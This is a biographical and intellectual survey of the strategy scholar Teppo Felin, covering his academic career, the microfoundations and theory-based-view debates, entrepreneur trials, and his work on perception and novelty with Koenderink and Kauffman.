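# Teppo Felin: his career in strategy research and how he came to write about AI

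## Education, academic posts and editorial work

Teppo Felin is a Finnish-born scholar of business strategy and the Ion Foundation Endowed Professor at the University of Utah's David Eccles School of Business in Salt Lake City. In most of his work, he argues that people and firms act on their own theories, which determine what data they look for. He first applied this idea to companies, later to human vision and evolution, and in recent years to artificial intelligence (AI), which he thinks cannot take over the reasoning behind a new strategy or a new scientific hypothesis.

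Felin moved to the University of Utah in Salt Lake City in 2025 from Utah State University, a separate university in Logan. A November 2025 notice in the *Newsroom* of Utah's David Eccles School of Business names him the school's "Researcher of the Month" and gives 2025 as the year he joined. His old staff page at Utah State's Huntsman School of Business still lists him as a professor there, though the last course on it is from spring 2025.

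### Strategy, organization theory and bounded rationality

Strategy, as an academic field, is the study of why some firms do better than others and how they choose what to do. For example, two airlines may fly the same aircraft between similar cities, yet one makes money for thirty years while the other goes in and out of bankruptcy. Such gaps often last, although simple economics predicts that they should close because the weaker firm can see what the stronger one does and copy it. To explain why they last, some strategy scholars look at the industry and the firm's position in it, while others look for resources and skills that rivals can't buy or imitate. Felin looks at what the people who run the firm believed in the first place.

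Organization theory is the study of how organizations of all kinds, including companies, hospitals and armies, form, hold together and change. Its questions need not be about profit. An organization theorist might ask, for example, why hospitals across a country end up with the same departments, whether or not those departments help patients.

Felin trained in both strategy and organization research, and later helped to edit the journal *Strategic Organization*. Business schools teach both subjects, but the people who research them have drifted apart. According to *SO! Far, SO! Good* (Alexy, Berchicci and colleagues, 2022), an editorial for the journal's twentieth anniversary, its founders started it to counter this drift. They saw two sets of journals, professional associations and research agendas forming, with strategy research based on economics and organization research based on sociology.

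Much of what he has written since argues against bounded rationality, an idea that both fields took from Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist who also helped found AI research. In the textbook model of rational choice, a person knows every option, works out what each would bring and takes the best. Simon objected that nobody can do this. He argued that people have limited information and limited ability to compute, so they go through options one at a time and stop at the first that is good enough, which he called "satisficing". For example, someone selling a house settles on a price she would accept, say $400,000, and takes the first bid that reaches it. If no bids come, she lowers the figure.

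In the textbook model of choice, a person compares all the available options and picks the one she values most. In Simon's model, she considers options as they turn up and takes the first that meets a level she has decided to accept. Felin objects that both models assume the options already exist, and he asks where an option comes from when nobody has thought of it yet. He has also pursued this objection in work on Simon's own topics. He published an article on satisficing with the engineer Wynn Stirling in 2016, and in 2020 he contributed a chapter to the *Handbook of Bounded Rationality*, whose other contributors include the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

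### Helsinki, Utah and Brigham Young

Felin grew up in Helsinki. Before he became an academic, he worked in venture capital, which gave him first-hand experience of the kind of decision he would later write about. He did this work in Munich and in Amman, Jordan, according to the Huntsman School of Business' *Teppo Felin of Oxford University, to become the Douglas D. Anderson Professor* (2021). He then completed a doctorate in organization theory and strategy at the University of Utah in 2005. He was a visiting professor at Emory University's Goizueta Business School in Atlanta in the 2004–05 academic year.

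His first long appointment was at the Marriott School of Brigham Young University, in Provo, Utah, from 2005 to 2013. He started there as an assistant professor, though some accounts say associate professor. His own website, *Teppo Felin*, gives the post as "Assistant and Associate Professor", and *About Authors* (2010), the contributor notes in the January–February issue of the journal *Organization Science*, still lists him as an assistant professor, so he was promoted between 2010 and his departure in 2013. He also held a visiting post at the Helsinki University of Technology in 2007 and, at some point before Utah State, an appointment at Lund University in Sweden.

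At Brigham Young he and the sociologist Brayden King ran a blog, orgtheory.net, on organization theory, strategy, human resources and scientific method. In *orgtheory.net*, a post on a rival blog, Peter Klein (2006) complained that there were too few good management blogs but called theirs an exception. The economist Nicolai Foss, already a co-author of Felin's, agreed in the comments and added that the two bloggers "argue between themselves". The next comment, under the name "Mary Rosh", called the blog brilliant, and Felin admitted a line later that he had written it. He was imitating the economist John Lott, who had used that name to defend his own work online.

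In 2010 King and Felin published a paper in *Organization Science* with their colleague David Whetten that treats the organization as a social actor, which acts in its own right and is more than a crowd of employees. Over the same years, Felin and Foss were arguing for explanations that begin with individuals. One can hold both views, since individuals may be what gives an organization its ability to act, but they favor different kinds of explanation, and Felin's later work focuses on individuals.

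### Oxford

Felin was Professor of Strategy at the University of Oxford's Saïd Business School from 2013 to 2021. In 2015–16 he headed the school's academic area, roughly a department, for strategy, organization theory, international business and marketing. From 2016 until he left, he directed the Oxford Diploma in Strategy and Innovation, a part-time course for working executives, and sat on the board of the university's Centre for Corporate Reputation.

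Felin and Nir Vulkan taught an online course on blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies, between 2017 and 2020. From 2019 to 2021 he worked with Julian Allwood and other engineers at the University of Cambridge on UK FIRES, a project about the future of British industrial strategy that had £5 million from the public research council for engineering. According to the project's page *University of Oxford*, he contributed expertise on how companies make decisions. At Oxford's school of government, he also co-founded an initiative called Foundations of Value and Values, whose members included the philosopher Ruth Chang and the economist Paul Collier.

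While at Oxford, he also began to speak publicly about AI. His list of talks and broadcasts from around 2018 includes a BBC interview on big data, artificial intelligence and the "fallacy of obviousness", his name for the mistake of assuming that people can see what matters in a scene or dataset without having a question in mind. He made this argument more than four years before ChatGPT was released, and later applied it to large language models.

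### Utah State and the return to Salt Lake City

Utah State University announced Felin's appointment in January 2021. On July 1 he became the first holder of the Douglas D. Anderson chair of strategy and entrepreneurship in its Jon M. Huntsman School of Business, one of five professorships that the Huntsman family's foundation had set up in 2019. He had taught the school's visiting students at Oxford nearly every year since 2013. The school then credited him with about 60 publications.

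The job also made Felin founding director of an Institute for Interdisciplinary Study, which was intended to connect business research with biology, psychology, computer science, engineering and the humanities, and to build ties with technology companies in Utah. Felin told Caliendo (2021), in *Welcome Dr. Teppo Felin*, that casual conversation with scholars from other fields leads to a deeper understanding of the world. At the time, he was applying ideas from biology to decisions inside organizations. He taught courses on marketing strategy, strategic planning and critical thinking for managers.

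His present post connects him with the ION Management Science Lab, which existed before he arrived. In August 2024, the University of Utah announced a $12 million gift from Andrea Pignataro, founder of the financial software company ION Group, and the ION Foundation to set up the lab in its business school (Utah Business, 2024). The lab aims to help managers and entrepreneurs approach decisions as scientists would, by forming theories and testing them in experiments. Its research also covers leadership, organization design and pay transparency.

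Felin now runs the lab with Todd Zenger, his most frequent co-author of recent years. The David Eccles School of Business' *Team* page lists the two men as co-executive directors, along with seventeen fellows. Nine of the fellows have written papers with Felin, so the lab is in good part a group of existing collaborators. The ION Management Science Lab's *About* page gives its mission as simplifying complex decisions with "data-driven insights", which is odd because both directors have spent years arguing that theory comes before data.

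### Editorial work

Felin's longest editorial commitment was to *Strategic Organization*, a journal founded to combine his two fields. In 2013 he co-signed its introduction to a forum on whether the "business model" is a useful concept. He was still a co-editor when Gianmario Verona of Bocconi University in Milan joined the team, an appointment Todesco reported at the time in *Gianmario Verona New CoEditor of Strategic Organization*. Alexy and colleagues date Verona's term to 2016 and 2017. Felin had apparently stepped down by February 2020, since he did not sign the journal's annual notice, *2020 News and Announcements from the Co-editors* (Berchicci, Dowell and colleagues, 2020).

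During his Oxford years he was also an associate editor of *Academy of Management Annals*, which publishes long surveys of whole areas of management research. His present staff page at the David Eccles School of Business, *Teppo Felin*, lists both editorial roles in the past tense, though some accounts still give them as current.

The special issues he has organized show his interests better than his titles do. In 2012 he edited one for *Managerial and Decision Economics* on markets and the wisdom of crowds, the claim that the pooled guess of many people tends to be more accurate than one person's guess. Its contributors included a political scientist, a physicist and the biologist David Sumpter. In 2015 he introduced a forum on minds and institutions in the *Journal of Institutional Economics*. In 2017 he organized a special issue of *Strategic Organization* with Karim Lakhani and Michael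 Tushman of Harvard Business School on what crowds contribute to innovation.

Felin, Zenger and the economist Alfonso Gambardella organized an October 2023 conference in Milan and an accompanying special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*. Both were on what Felin and Zenger call the theory-based view, in which firms and entrepreneurs hold their own theories about how to create value. Felin and Zenger had published a statement of that view in the journal in 2017, and Felin's main paper on AI came out there in 2024. Zenger is now the journal's editor in chief, according to the David Eccles School of Business' *Todd Zenger*.

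### Collaborators

Felin rarely writes alone, and his subjects have changed with his co-authors. From 2005 he worked with Nicolai Foss, a Danish economist who studies firms, on microfoundations, which explain what organizations do through the individuals in them and those individuals' interactions. By 2009 he and Todd Zenger, a strategy scholar, were writing about entrepreneurs as theorists. Around 2020 Alfonso Gambardella, who teaches at Bocconi, joined them to work on how start-ups should run experiments.

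Felin began working with most of his collaborators outside business schools after 2013. Stuart Kauffman, an evolutionary biologist, has written with him since 2014 on how new things arise in nature and in the economy. Caryn Devins, a legal scholar, worked with Felin and Kauffman on what that research implies for the design of laws. In 2017, Felin published a long paper on perception and rationality with Jan Koenderink, who studies vision, and Joachim Krueger, a psychologist at Brown University.

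George Ellis, a mathematician and physicist, has said that his collaboration with Felin began when Felin found out he was in Oxford and asked to meet him about an article on physics, complexity and causality that Ellis had published in *Nature*. They talked about causation in physics, biology and the social sciences, and about how perception guides action. Ellis told the Huntsman School of Business that one result was "The data-hypothesis relationship", a 2021 paper in *Genome Biology* that Felin initiated. They wrote it with Koenderink, Krueger and the Oxford biologist Denis Noble.

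Felin wrote about AI with colleagues from his time at the Saïd Business School. He wrote the 2024 paper in *Strategy Science* with Matthias Holweg, a specialist in operations management. In 2025, he and Mari Sako, who studies business and professional work, wrote about whether AI's skill at prediction carries over to decisions. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, joined them for a working paper later that year.

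## Research on firms and entrepreneurs, with Nicolai Foss and Todd Zenger

### Microfoundations

In 2005 Felin and Foss published a short essay in *Strategic Organization* that started a long argument in their field. Many strategy scholars at the time explained a firm's success by its routines and capabilities. A routine is a way of doing things that a firm repeats, such as the steps an airline follows to unload a plane, clean it and get it back in the air. A capability is something the firm can do reliably, often because it has good routines.

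Felin and Foss objected that these words describe the firm as a whole and leave out the people in it. If one airline turns its planes around in thirty minutes and a rival needs fifty, saying that the first has a better "turnaround capability" mostly restates the fact. Foss (2006) added in *Structure and Agency* that routines and capabilities lacked clear definitions and measures.

Felin and Foss wanted to explain a firm's results through the actions of individuals. In *Individuals and Organizations* (2006), they used a model, taken from a diagram by the sociologist James Coleman, in which something about the firm affects a person, the person acts, and many people's actions combine into a result for the firm. At the airline, a bonus shared by the whole ground crew might give a baggage handler a reason to help the cleaners, so the plane leaves early. Felin and Foss complained that most capabilities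 research linked one fact about the firm directly to another, leaving out the individuals. The correlation may be real, but a manager who knows only the correlation can't tell when it will fail.

They still allowed scholars to speak of capabilities as "explanatory shorthand", as long as everyone remembered what it stood for. Their reasons for insisting on this were partly practical. In *Microfoundations*, a short book on the movement that grew out of the essay, Foss and Linder point out that managers cannot act on a capability directly, but can hire people, retrain them or reorganize their work. In 2007, Felin and William Hesterly made the more radical argument that what looks like a firm's capability may be a by-product of similarly able people choosing to work at the same place. If they are right, a rival gains little by copying the firm's routines but a lot by hiring away its staff.

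Foss (2012), in *Micro-foundations All Over the Place*, recalled "considerable hostility" to the essay's argument, which he and Felin had thought "obviously true". At a 2008 conference in Copenhagen, Foss and the sociologist Peter Abell debated it against Sidney Winter and Thorbjørn Knudsen. Winter and Richard Nelson had written the 1982 book that made routines central to the study of firms.

Foss and Linder concede that the aggressive tone put some scholars off. They deny that the movement was covertly bringing economists' model of rational choice into management theory. But in 2006 Felin and Foss had openly called for "a rational choice program" in management research. Felin has since turned against the textbook version of that model.

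The economist Geoffrey Hodgson criticized the project on philosophical grounds in *The Mirage of Microfoundations* (2011), published in a special issue that Felin and Foss helped to edit. He agreed that organizations need individuals but argued that they also need social relations. He also asked why explanation should stop at individuals rather than continue down to neurons and atoms. Economists, he added, had already tried and failed to derive the behavior of whole economies from the choices of individuals. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that even if every person in an economy chooses rationally, total demand for a good can respond to prices in almost any way.

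Hodgson's complaint about relations is largely about wording, since Felin and Foss wrote of individual "action and interaction" throughout. Stopping at individuals, rather than going down to neurons, also makes sense for managers, since they hire people. The objection from economics is harder to answer. It concerns the last step in Coleman's diagram, where individual actions combine into a collective outcome. Knowing a great deal about the individuals may not be enough to work out what that outcome will be.

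### Experience and the "poverty of stimulus"

A second dispute was about where capabilities come from. The usual answer was experience, meaning that a firm gets better at something by doing it many times. Felin and Foss (2010) argued that experience can't fully explain capabilities in *The endogenous origins of experience, routines, and organizational capabilities*, which came out in print in 2011. They borrowed the phrase "poverty of stimulus" from debates about language. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that children hear too little speech, much of it broken off or garbled, to work out grammar from it alone, so the mind must contribute something.

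Felin and Foss thought the same was true of firms. They listed five problems with treating experience as the cause of capabilities, including the problem of origins and the problem of the environment. The airline illustrates both. The first crew to attempt a twenty-minute turnaround had never done one, so something other than experience must have prompted the attempt. A competitor may have flown the same routes for just as long without ever trying it, so similar surroundings don't reliably produce similar firms.

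Three replies appeared in the same journal. Winter (2011), in *Problems at the Foundation*, found some valuable points but called Felin and Foss's assessment "largely off target". They had traced research on routines to behaviorism, B. F. Skinner's psychology, which explains behavior by stimulus and reward. Winter thought this implausible and said they had passed over the parts of the research that plainly contradicted it. Pentland (2010), in *The foundation is solid, if you know where to look*, said that Felin and Foss's core claims were at odds with the findings of researchers who had watched people carry out routines at work. One of these researchers, Martha Feldman, had described routines as a source of continuous change, not as mindless repetition.

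Felin and Foss had quoted Hodgson and Knudsen's statement that habits "depend crucially upon stimuli from the social environment" as a view opposed to their own. In *Poverty of stimulus and absence of cause* (2011), Hodgson and Knudsen replied that a cause can be necessary without being sufficient, as oxygen is for fire. In their own model, a person's state of mind affects what feedback she seeks and how she reads it, and the feedback then changes her state of mind. They also pressed Felin and Foss on what does cause human choices, if the environment doesn't. Felin and Foss had written in their own 2011 paper of free will and causal "wiggle room". Hodgson and Knudsen asked whether this meant that intentions have no cause, which they said would put part of human behavior beyond the reach of science.

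In *The (proper) microfoundations of routines and capabilities*, printed in 2012, Felin and Foss (2011) answered that their critics had reinforced several of their points. They took up the question of uncaused causes and proposed a "rationalist alternative" to explanations from experience. Hodgson and Knudsen seem right on the narrow point, since the poverty of stimulus shows that experience is not enough, but not that it isn't a cause. Felin's later work, though, requires only the weaker claim that experience is not enough. That claim leaves room for the mind to add something, and he has since spent much of his career studying what it adds.

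Tempers cooled fairly quickly. In 2012 Felin and Knudsen, one of his critics, published a paper together on new firms. Winter, in *Habit, Deliberation and Action*, still complained that the microfoundations camp tended to ignore empirical research, but he granted that it had "a valid core concern" about how individuals relate to organizations. Foss (2013), in *Microfoundations Conference in Copenhagen, June 13-15, 2014*, took this concession as a sign that the two sides were converging. In 2015 Felin, Foss and Robert Ployhart surveyed the movement in *Academy of Management Annals*. Ten years later their survey won the journal's Decade Award, according to the Academy of Management's *2025 Publication Awards* (2025).

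### The theory-based view

While he was arguing with Winter about experience, Felin was working out an alternative with Todd Zenger. In their 2009 paper "Entrepreneurs as theorists", they proposed that new strategies begin with a theory. An entrepreneur imagines something that doesn't exist yet and reasons about what would have to be true for it to work, much as a scientist reasons from a hypothesis. In *The Theory-Based View* (2017), Felin and Zenger developed this into a general account of firms. One of their examples is Airbnb, whose well-documented early history can be followed step by step.

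Airbnb started with a belief that most other people didn't share, that strangers would routinely pay to sleep in one another's homes. Brian Chesky and Joe Gebbia came to believe this after renting out air mattresses on the floor of their San Francisco apartment in October 2007, when a design conference had filled the city's hotels. In 2008 they tried to raise $150,000 and were introduced to seven investors. Five turned them down and two never replied. Felin later called this kind of belief, which runs ahead of the evidence, a case of data–belief asymmetry.

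The entrepreneur then has to turn the belief into a theory of how to create value. Travelers were paying for hotel rooms while millions of spare bedrooms stood empty, so a website that matched travelers with hosts could leave both better off and take a fee. Unlike a hunch, a theory like this has parts, and each part can turn out to be wrong.

Founders also use their theory to decide which problems to solve. If Airbnb's theory was right, the main obstacle was trust, because guests and hosts had to feel safe with strangers. A hotel manager looking at the same market would have worried about occupancy rates. Felin and Zenger argue that the problems each person sees come from their beliefs about what is going on, rather than from the market data.

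Experiments come next. In 2009 Airbnb was earning about $200 a week. The founders noticed that New York listings had poor photographs, so they rented a good camera and went door to door taking better ones. Weekly revenue soon doubled. The test was crude, with no comparison group, but they probably wouldn't have thought of it without the idea that guests were hesitating because they couldn't tell what they would find.

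Finally, assets look cheap to someone who holds the theory. Strategy scholars had long known that a firm can't profit from buying a resource if everyone agrees on what it is worth, because the price will already reflect that. The buyer has to see more value in it than others do, and Felin and Zenger say that theories are why some buyers do. Airbnb illustrates this only loosely, since it never bought the spare bedrooms. Apple, another of their examples, fits better. In 1979 it let Xerox buy Apple shares in exchange for a look inside a Xerox laboratory, where engineers had built a computer controlled with a mouse. Xerox had owned the technology for years, but its managers had made little of it.

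The problem with such examples is that they are chosen in hindsight. A business school can always find a theory behind a famous success, but plenty of founders have also turned a belief nobody shared into a theory, worked on the problems that followed from it, and lost all their money. Finding out whether theorizing helps requires comparing people who do it with similar people who don't.

### Trials with entrepreneurs

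Felin, Gambardella and Zenger say in *Theory-Based Decisions* (2024) that entrepreneurs and managers "should act like scientists". Researchers can test this advice by teaching it to some founders and not to others.

Arnaldo Camuffo, Alessandro Cordova, Alfonso Gambardella and Chiara Spina did so in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020). They randomly assigned 116 Italian start-ups to two groups and followed them for about a year, collecting data at sixteen points. Both groups had ten training sessions on how to get feedback from customers and judge whether an idea was feasible. One group also learned to set out a theory of why their idea should work, derive hypotheses from it and test them rigorously. The other group followed their own intuitions about how to use the tools.

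The treated start-ups performed better and were more likely to switch to a different idea. Both groups spent the same time in class, so extra attention from instructors can't easily explain the difference.

In 2024, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues reported a much larger test, which pooled four trials with 759 firms. Treated founders were more likely than the others to abandon their ideas, whereas in the first trial they had been no more likely to drop out. They also tended to change direction once or twice, while untreated founders more often changed either not at all or many times. So one benefit of the training may be that founders give up on bad ideas sooner.

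Elena Novelli and Spina analyzed one of the four trials, a London study of 261 firms, separately in *Making Business Model Decisions Like Scientists* (2024). They also found better economic performance in the treated group. Since the pooled study includes the same firms, the two results are not independent.

In all of these trials the treated founders learned to theorize and to test rigorously at the same time, so the results can't separate the effects of the two. A trial in Tanzania by Rajshree Agarwal and colleagues, *Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?*, comes closer to Felin's question. One group of entrepreneurs learned to gather and use evidence, and the other learned to combine evidence with a theory of how their business creates value. The second group did better, which is the best experimental support so far for the claim that theory adds something to data.

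None of the trials tests where theories come from. The founders arrived with an idea, and the instructors taught them to state it clearly and check it. A worksheet can improve someone's reasoning about a business, but that doesn't show that human minds form theories in a way that experience can't explain. The results would look the same if the founders had put their ideas together from things they had seen and read.

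The researchers who ran the trials also have ties to the theory. Gambardella co-wrote both the trial papers and the main statements of the theory-based view, and Felin lists a 2019 project on strategy for start-ups with Camuffo, Gambardella, Novelli and Spina. Random assignment protects against many biases, but trials by researchers with no stake in the theory would be useful.

### Lean startup and Bayesian entrepreneurship

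Most founders who have heard of business experiments know them from the "lean startup" method, which the entrepreneurs Steve Blank and Eric Ries made popular. It tells founders to get out of the office and talk to customers, build a "minimum viable product" that is just good enough to show people, and change course quickly if the response is poor. Felin, Gambardella, Zenger and the economist Scott Stern criticized the method in *Lean Startup and the Business Model* (2020). They liked its use of experiments but argued that it gives founders little help in deciding what to test and pushes them toward small improvements. Customers can react only to what they are shown, and quick, cheap tests favor ideas that are easy to try. On this view, a founder with an ambitious theory may need to ignore early feedback, because the product that would prove her right doesn't exist yet.

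Nancy Bocken and Yuliya Snihur replied the same year that lean methods can also produce novelty. They argued that founders who experiment early reduce their uncertainty, bring other people into the project and learn with them, which may lead them to a business model they could not have planned. Snihur and Felin returned to the question with Christopher Tucci and Novelli in 2025, in a published debate on whether lean startup was a great leap.

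The trials provide some evidence on this dispute but don't settle it. In the first Italian trial, both groups learned to seek feedback from the market, which is the core of the lean method, and the founders who added a theory did better. This supports Felin's view that feedback works better with a theory behind it. The trial doesn't show that lean methods are harmful or lead to timid ideas, because every founder in it used some version of them.

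Felin's disagreement with Bayesian accounts of entrepreneurship is more abstract. Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose a founder gives her idea a 10% chance of being good. She runs a pilot that would succeed 60% of the time if the idea is good and 20% of the time if it isn't, and it succeeds. Her new estimate is 0.10 × 0.60 divided by (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20), or 25%. The rule gives the exact change from 10% to 25%, but it doesn't explain how she thought of the idea, why she ran that pilot, or where the 60% and 20% came from.

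Timo Ehrig, Felin and Zenger make a similar argument in "Causal reasoning and the scientific entrepreneur: Beyond Bayes" (2025). They argue that entrepreneurs need causal reasoning, meaning an account of what would happen, and why, if they changed something. Updating the probabilities of possibilities they already see is not enough. Felin, partly influenced by Kauffman, makes the same criticism of models in which firms search through options that someone else has laid out.

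The chapter appeared in *Bayesian Entrepreneurship*, a book whose editors include Gambardella, Camuffo and Stern, so the disagreement is a friendly one. The Bayesian side has a good reply, which is that its models let founders start from different beliefs and use those differences to explain why one person sees an opportunity where another sees none. A theory can supply the starting belief and suggest the experiment, and Bayes' rule can then update the belief based on the results.

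The reply doesn't cover ideas nobody has had yet. A careful Bayesian can set aside, say, 5% for "something I haven't thought of", but she can't say how likely the pilot would be to succeed if that something were true. She has to think of the possibility before she can apply Bayes' rule to it.

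## Research on perception and novelty, with Jan Koenderink and Stuart Kauffman

Founders can only act on possibilities that occur to them, and what occurs to them depends partly on what they notice. Felin published a paper on this in 2016 with the vision scientist Jan Koenderink and a psychologist. He and the biologist Stuart Kauffman had begun publishing in 2014 on whether anyone could list the possibilities at all.

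### The all-seeing eye

In *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye*, Felin, Koenderink and Krueger (2016) argued that the best-known critics of textbook rationality, Herbert Simon and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, still made its main mistake of assuming omniscience. Simon and Kahneman denied that the people they studied know everything. But Felin and his co-authors thought that they still treated the scientist as omniscient, because a researcher who says that someone has made an error must know the right answer. They called the scientist's view the "all-seeing eye".

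Simon liked to imagine an animal looking for food on a surface, able to see only a circle around itself. The food is there whether or not the animal sees it, and the scientist who drew the surface can see the whole surface. Kahneman relied on visual illusions. In one kind, two lines of equal length lie across a picture of railroad tracks running to the horizon, and the upper line looks longer. Felin and colleagues pointed out that the picture shows a scene with depth. The lines are equal on the paper, but a real beam farther down the track would have to be longer than a nearer one to look the same size, so whether the viewer is wrong depends on whether the question is about the paper or the track.

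They took their alternative from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each species lives in its own surroundings, made up of whatever matters to it. The same tree is a nesting place for one animal, food for another and an obstacle for a third. On this account, people also bring their questions and theories to what they see. Felin and colleagues wanted researchers to grant ordinary people "the same theoretical and scientific tools" that scientists use, as Felin and Zenger had already done for entrepreneurs.

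### The gorilla experiment

Their most telling example is an experiment that Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris published in 1999. Viewers watched a short film of two teams passing basketballs and counted the passes of the team in white. About halfway through, a person in a gorilla suit walked into the middle of the players, thumped its chest and left. Half of the viewers didn't notice, according to Scientific American's *How Blind Are We?*

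Kahneman took the gorilla experiment to show that people can be "blind to the obvious". Felin and colleagues thought the viewers had done well, because they were busy counting passes, as the experimenters had asked. Viewers could also miss the players' hair color, the color of the floor or the two large letter S's on the wall. A viewer told to watch for a gorilla would presumably get the number of passes wrong.

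Felin (2018) made the argument for readers of the online magazine *Aeon* in *The fallacy of obviousness*. He wrote that the list of obvious things in the film is extremely long, and that which of them seem obvious depends on what people are looking *for*. The fallacy is to pick one of them afterwards and treat it as something everyone should have seen.

Felin acknowledges in the essay that almost everyone notices the gorilla when watching without a task. Those viewers had no question in mind about gorillas, yet they noticed the gorilla and probably not the color of the floor. Large, odd, moving things seem to draw the eye. Felin could answer that viewers expect a ball game and the gorilla stands out against that expectation, but then almost any state of mind would count as a question. The experiment supports the narrower claim that giving people a question changes what they notice.

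Later experiments also make "blind" look like the wrong word. People who report missing an unexpected object still show some visual sensitivity to it, according to the British Psychological Society. So they had registered it even though nobody asked them to look for it.

### The psychologists answer

The journal that published the all-seeing eye paper also printed *Mind, rationality, and cognition* (Chater, Felin and colleagues, 2017), which contains seven commentaries on the paper and a reply. The physiologist Denis Noble and the psychologist Barry Schwartz sided with Felin, but most of the other commentators did not.

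David Funder, a personality psychologist, agreed that researchers hold people to unrealistic standards. But he thought a detached observer could look at the gorilla and then at the passes and see reality more fully, and he worried that talk of many rationalities sounded like "alternative facts". Felin, Koenderink and Krueger replied that they believed in facts, and that there were too many of them. They gave the example of a murder in a lecture hall. Detectives could forever collect true facts about cigar butts, wine stains, text messages, seating charts and bank records without learning who did it. A detective needs a suspicion before she can pick out which facts are evidence. This answers the charge about alternative facts, but Funder had not claimed that collecting facts is enough.

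Gerd Gigerenzer complained that Felin and his coauthors had attacked the wrong people. He studies heuristics, simple rules that work well in the right surroundings, and he said these rules need only be useful, not give a true picture of the world. For example, people see a shaded dot as a bump or a hollow because their brains assume that light comes from above. With Samuel Nordli and Peter Todd, he added that Simon hadn't assumed an all-seeing eye either, because he had been writing about situations where nobody can know the best answer.

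The reply was that a heuristic such as "search through cues in order of their validity" guides a person once she has a list of cues, but doesn't explain why those things are cues. Nordli, Todd and Gigerenzer's answer was that natural selection shaped animals to notice what helped their ancestors survive. This explains attention to food and predators well, but is less helpful in explaining why Brian Chesky saw a business in renting out air mattresses.

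Keith Stanovich, who studies individual differences in reasoning, was the harshest critic. He said that nothing important about rationality depends on theories of vision and that the authors were reviving disputes the field had settled long ago. He also had evidence that researchers don't simply impose their own standards on people. Most people who break a rule of probability or consistent choice agree with the rule when someone explains it to them.

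Felin and his co-authors answered with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither player gets anything if the other refuses. Under a narrow theory of rationality, the second player should accept even one cent, but many sensible people turn down an insulting offer. The example suits their argument because the "rational" answer is easy to dispute. It is a weaker reply to Stanovich's other cases, in which people give different answers to two wordings of one problem and then agree that the wording shouldn't have mattered. However, Schwartz cited a study by Deborah Frisch in which most people who had answered two such versions differently still insisted, when they saw them side by side, that they were different problems. So the evidence on what people accept after reflection is mixed.

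Schwartz also raised a difficulty that the authors had not addressed. Uexküll wrote about whole species, and every hungry squirrel sees much the same park. Felin's argument requires individuals of one species to see different things, because otherwise all founders would spot the same opportunities. Schwartz warned that if each person's history and aims shape what she sees, psychologists may be able to explain her choices afterwards but not predict them.

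### A gorilla in the data

The biologists Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same film. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, an editorial in *Genome Biology*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) argued that a scientist testing one idea may miss a better one in her data.

They invented a dataset of 1,786 people that listed each person's body mass index and number of steps on one day. They asked one group of students to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in their average number of steps, and to say what else the data showed. They asked the other group only what it could conclude. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a gorilla waving.

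Among the 33 students compared, those without the hypotheses had 4.8 times the odds of finding the gorilla (P = 0.034). With so few students, the true size of the effect is very uncertain. Yanai and Lercher noticed that the students with hypotheses had often not plotted the data, because they could answer their three questions without a plot.

Felin replied in the same journal with Koenderink, Krueger, Noble and the mathematician George Ellis. In *The data-hypothesis relationship* (2021), they accepted that a bad hypothesis is a liability but denied that anyone can explore data without a hypothesis. They argued that even a fishing expedition needs a net, and choosing the net means guessing what there is to catch. They also doubted that the gorilla represented a discovery, since a meteorologist loses nothing by missing a gorilla-shaped cloud. In an earlier study, 83% of radiologists looking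 for lung nodules had missed a gorilla inserted into the scans, though it was 48 times the size of a nodule. Felin and colleagues said the radiologists would presumably have found it if someone had asked them to look for an animal.

Yanai and Lercher (2021), in *The data-hypothesis conversation*, objected that their critics had stretched the word "hypothesis" to cover every hunch, expectation and statistical tool, when to most scientists it means an idea one sets out to test. They said the gorilla was only a way to find out who had plotted the data, and that distracting the students with hypotheses was the point. They also gave an example from Noble's own career in which the data came before the hypothesis. His colleagues had found an electrical current in the heart that behaved so strangely that they named it the "funny" current, and Noble and Dario DiFrancesco built a theory to explain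 it only later.

*Data bias*, a 2021 paper by Felin, Koenderink, Noble and colleagues, disputed this history. It argued that the recording of the "funny" current seemed odd only because an existing model of heart rhythm, partly Noble's own, had predicted that the current would reverse direction under certain conditions, and it didn't.

Felin and colleagues seem right about the heart, since a result can surprise only someone who expected something else. But Yanai and Lercher had said from the start that scientists need background knowledge to recognize a surprise. The remaining dispute is mostly over whether to call that background a hypothesis. Yanai and Lercher, unlike their critics, had an experiment on the practical question of whether concentrating on a specific hypothesis can make people overlook something else. Their result raises a problem for the advice that founders should start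 from a theory, because a founder busy testing her theory may also never plot the data.

### Uses that nobody can list

Felin's work with Kauffman began before the research on perception and is about what people can do with things. They wrote two papers with the economist Roger Koppl and the mathematician Giuseppe Longo, "Economic opportunity and evolution" (2014) and "Economics for a creative world" (2015). According to Felin, the second won the 2016 Elinor Ostrom Prize.

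Kauffman's usual example is a screwdriver. It drives screws, but it can also open a paint can or prop open a window, and someone could tie it to a pole, spear fish with it, and rent the spear out for a share of the catch. No rule leads from one use to the next. Each depends on what other objects are around and what somebody wants, and some of those objects and wants don't exist yet. Kauffman and Felin call such uses "unprestatable", meaning nobody can list them in advance.

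This is a problem for models of firms that search for a better strategy. In a common type, the modeler describes a firm by a set of yes-or-no choices. Ten choices give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible strategies, each with its own payoff, which together form a "landscape" with peaks and valleys. The firm changes one choice at a time and keeps the change if its payoff rises. It can get stuck on a low peak, which is how these models represent bounded rationality. Kauffman had developed the best-known version to study how genes evolve, and strategy scholars borrowed it.

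The firm in such a model can find any of the 1,024 strategies but never one that depends on an eleventh choice. A model of the hotel business in 2006 might have included room size, location and breakfast, but probably not whether the room was in a stranger's home. A modeler could easily add that choice after Airbnb's success, but would have learned about it from the founders. The models are still useful for studying how firms choose among known options.

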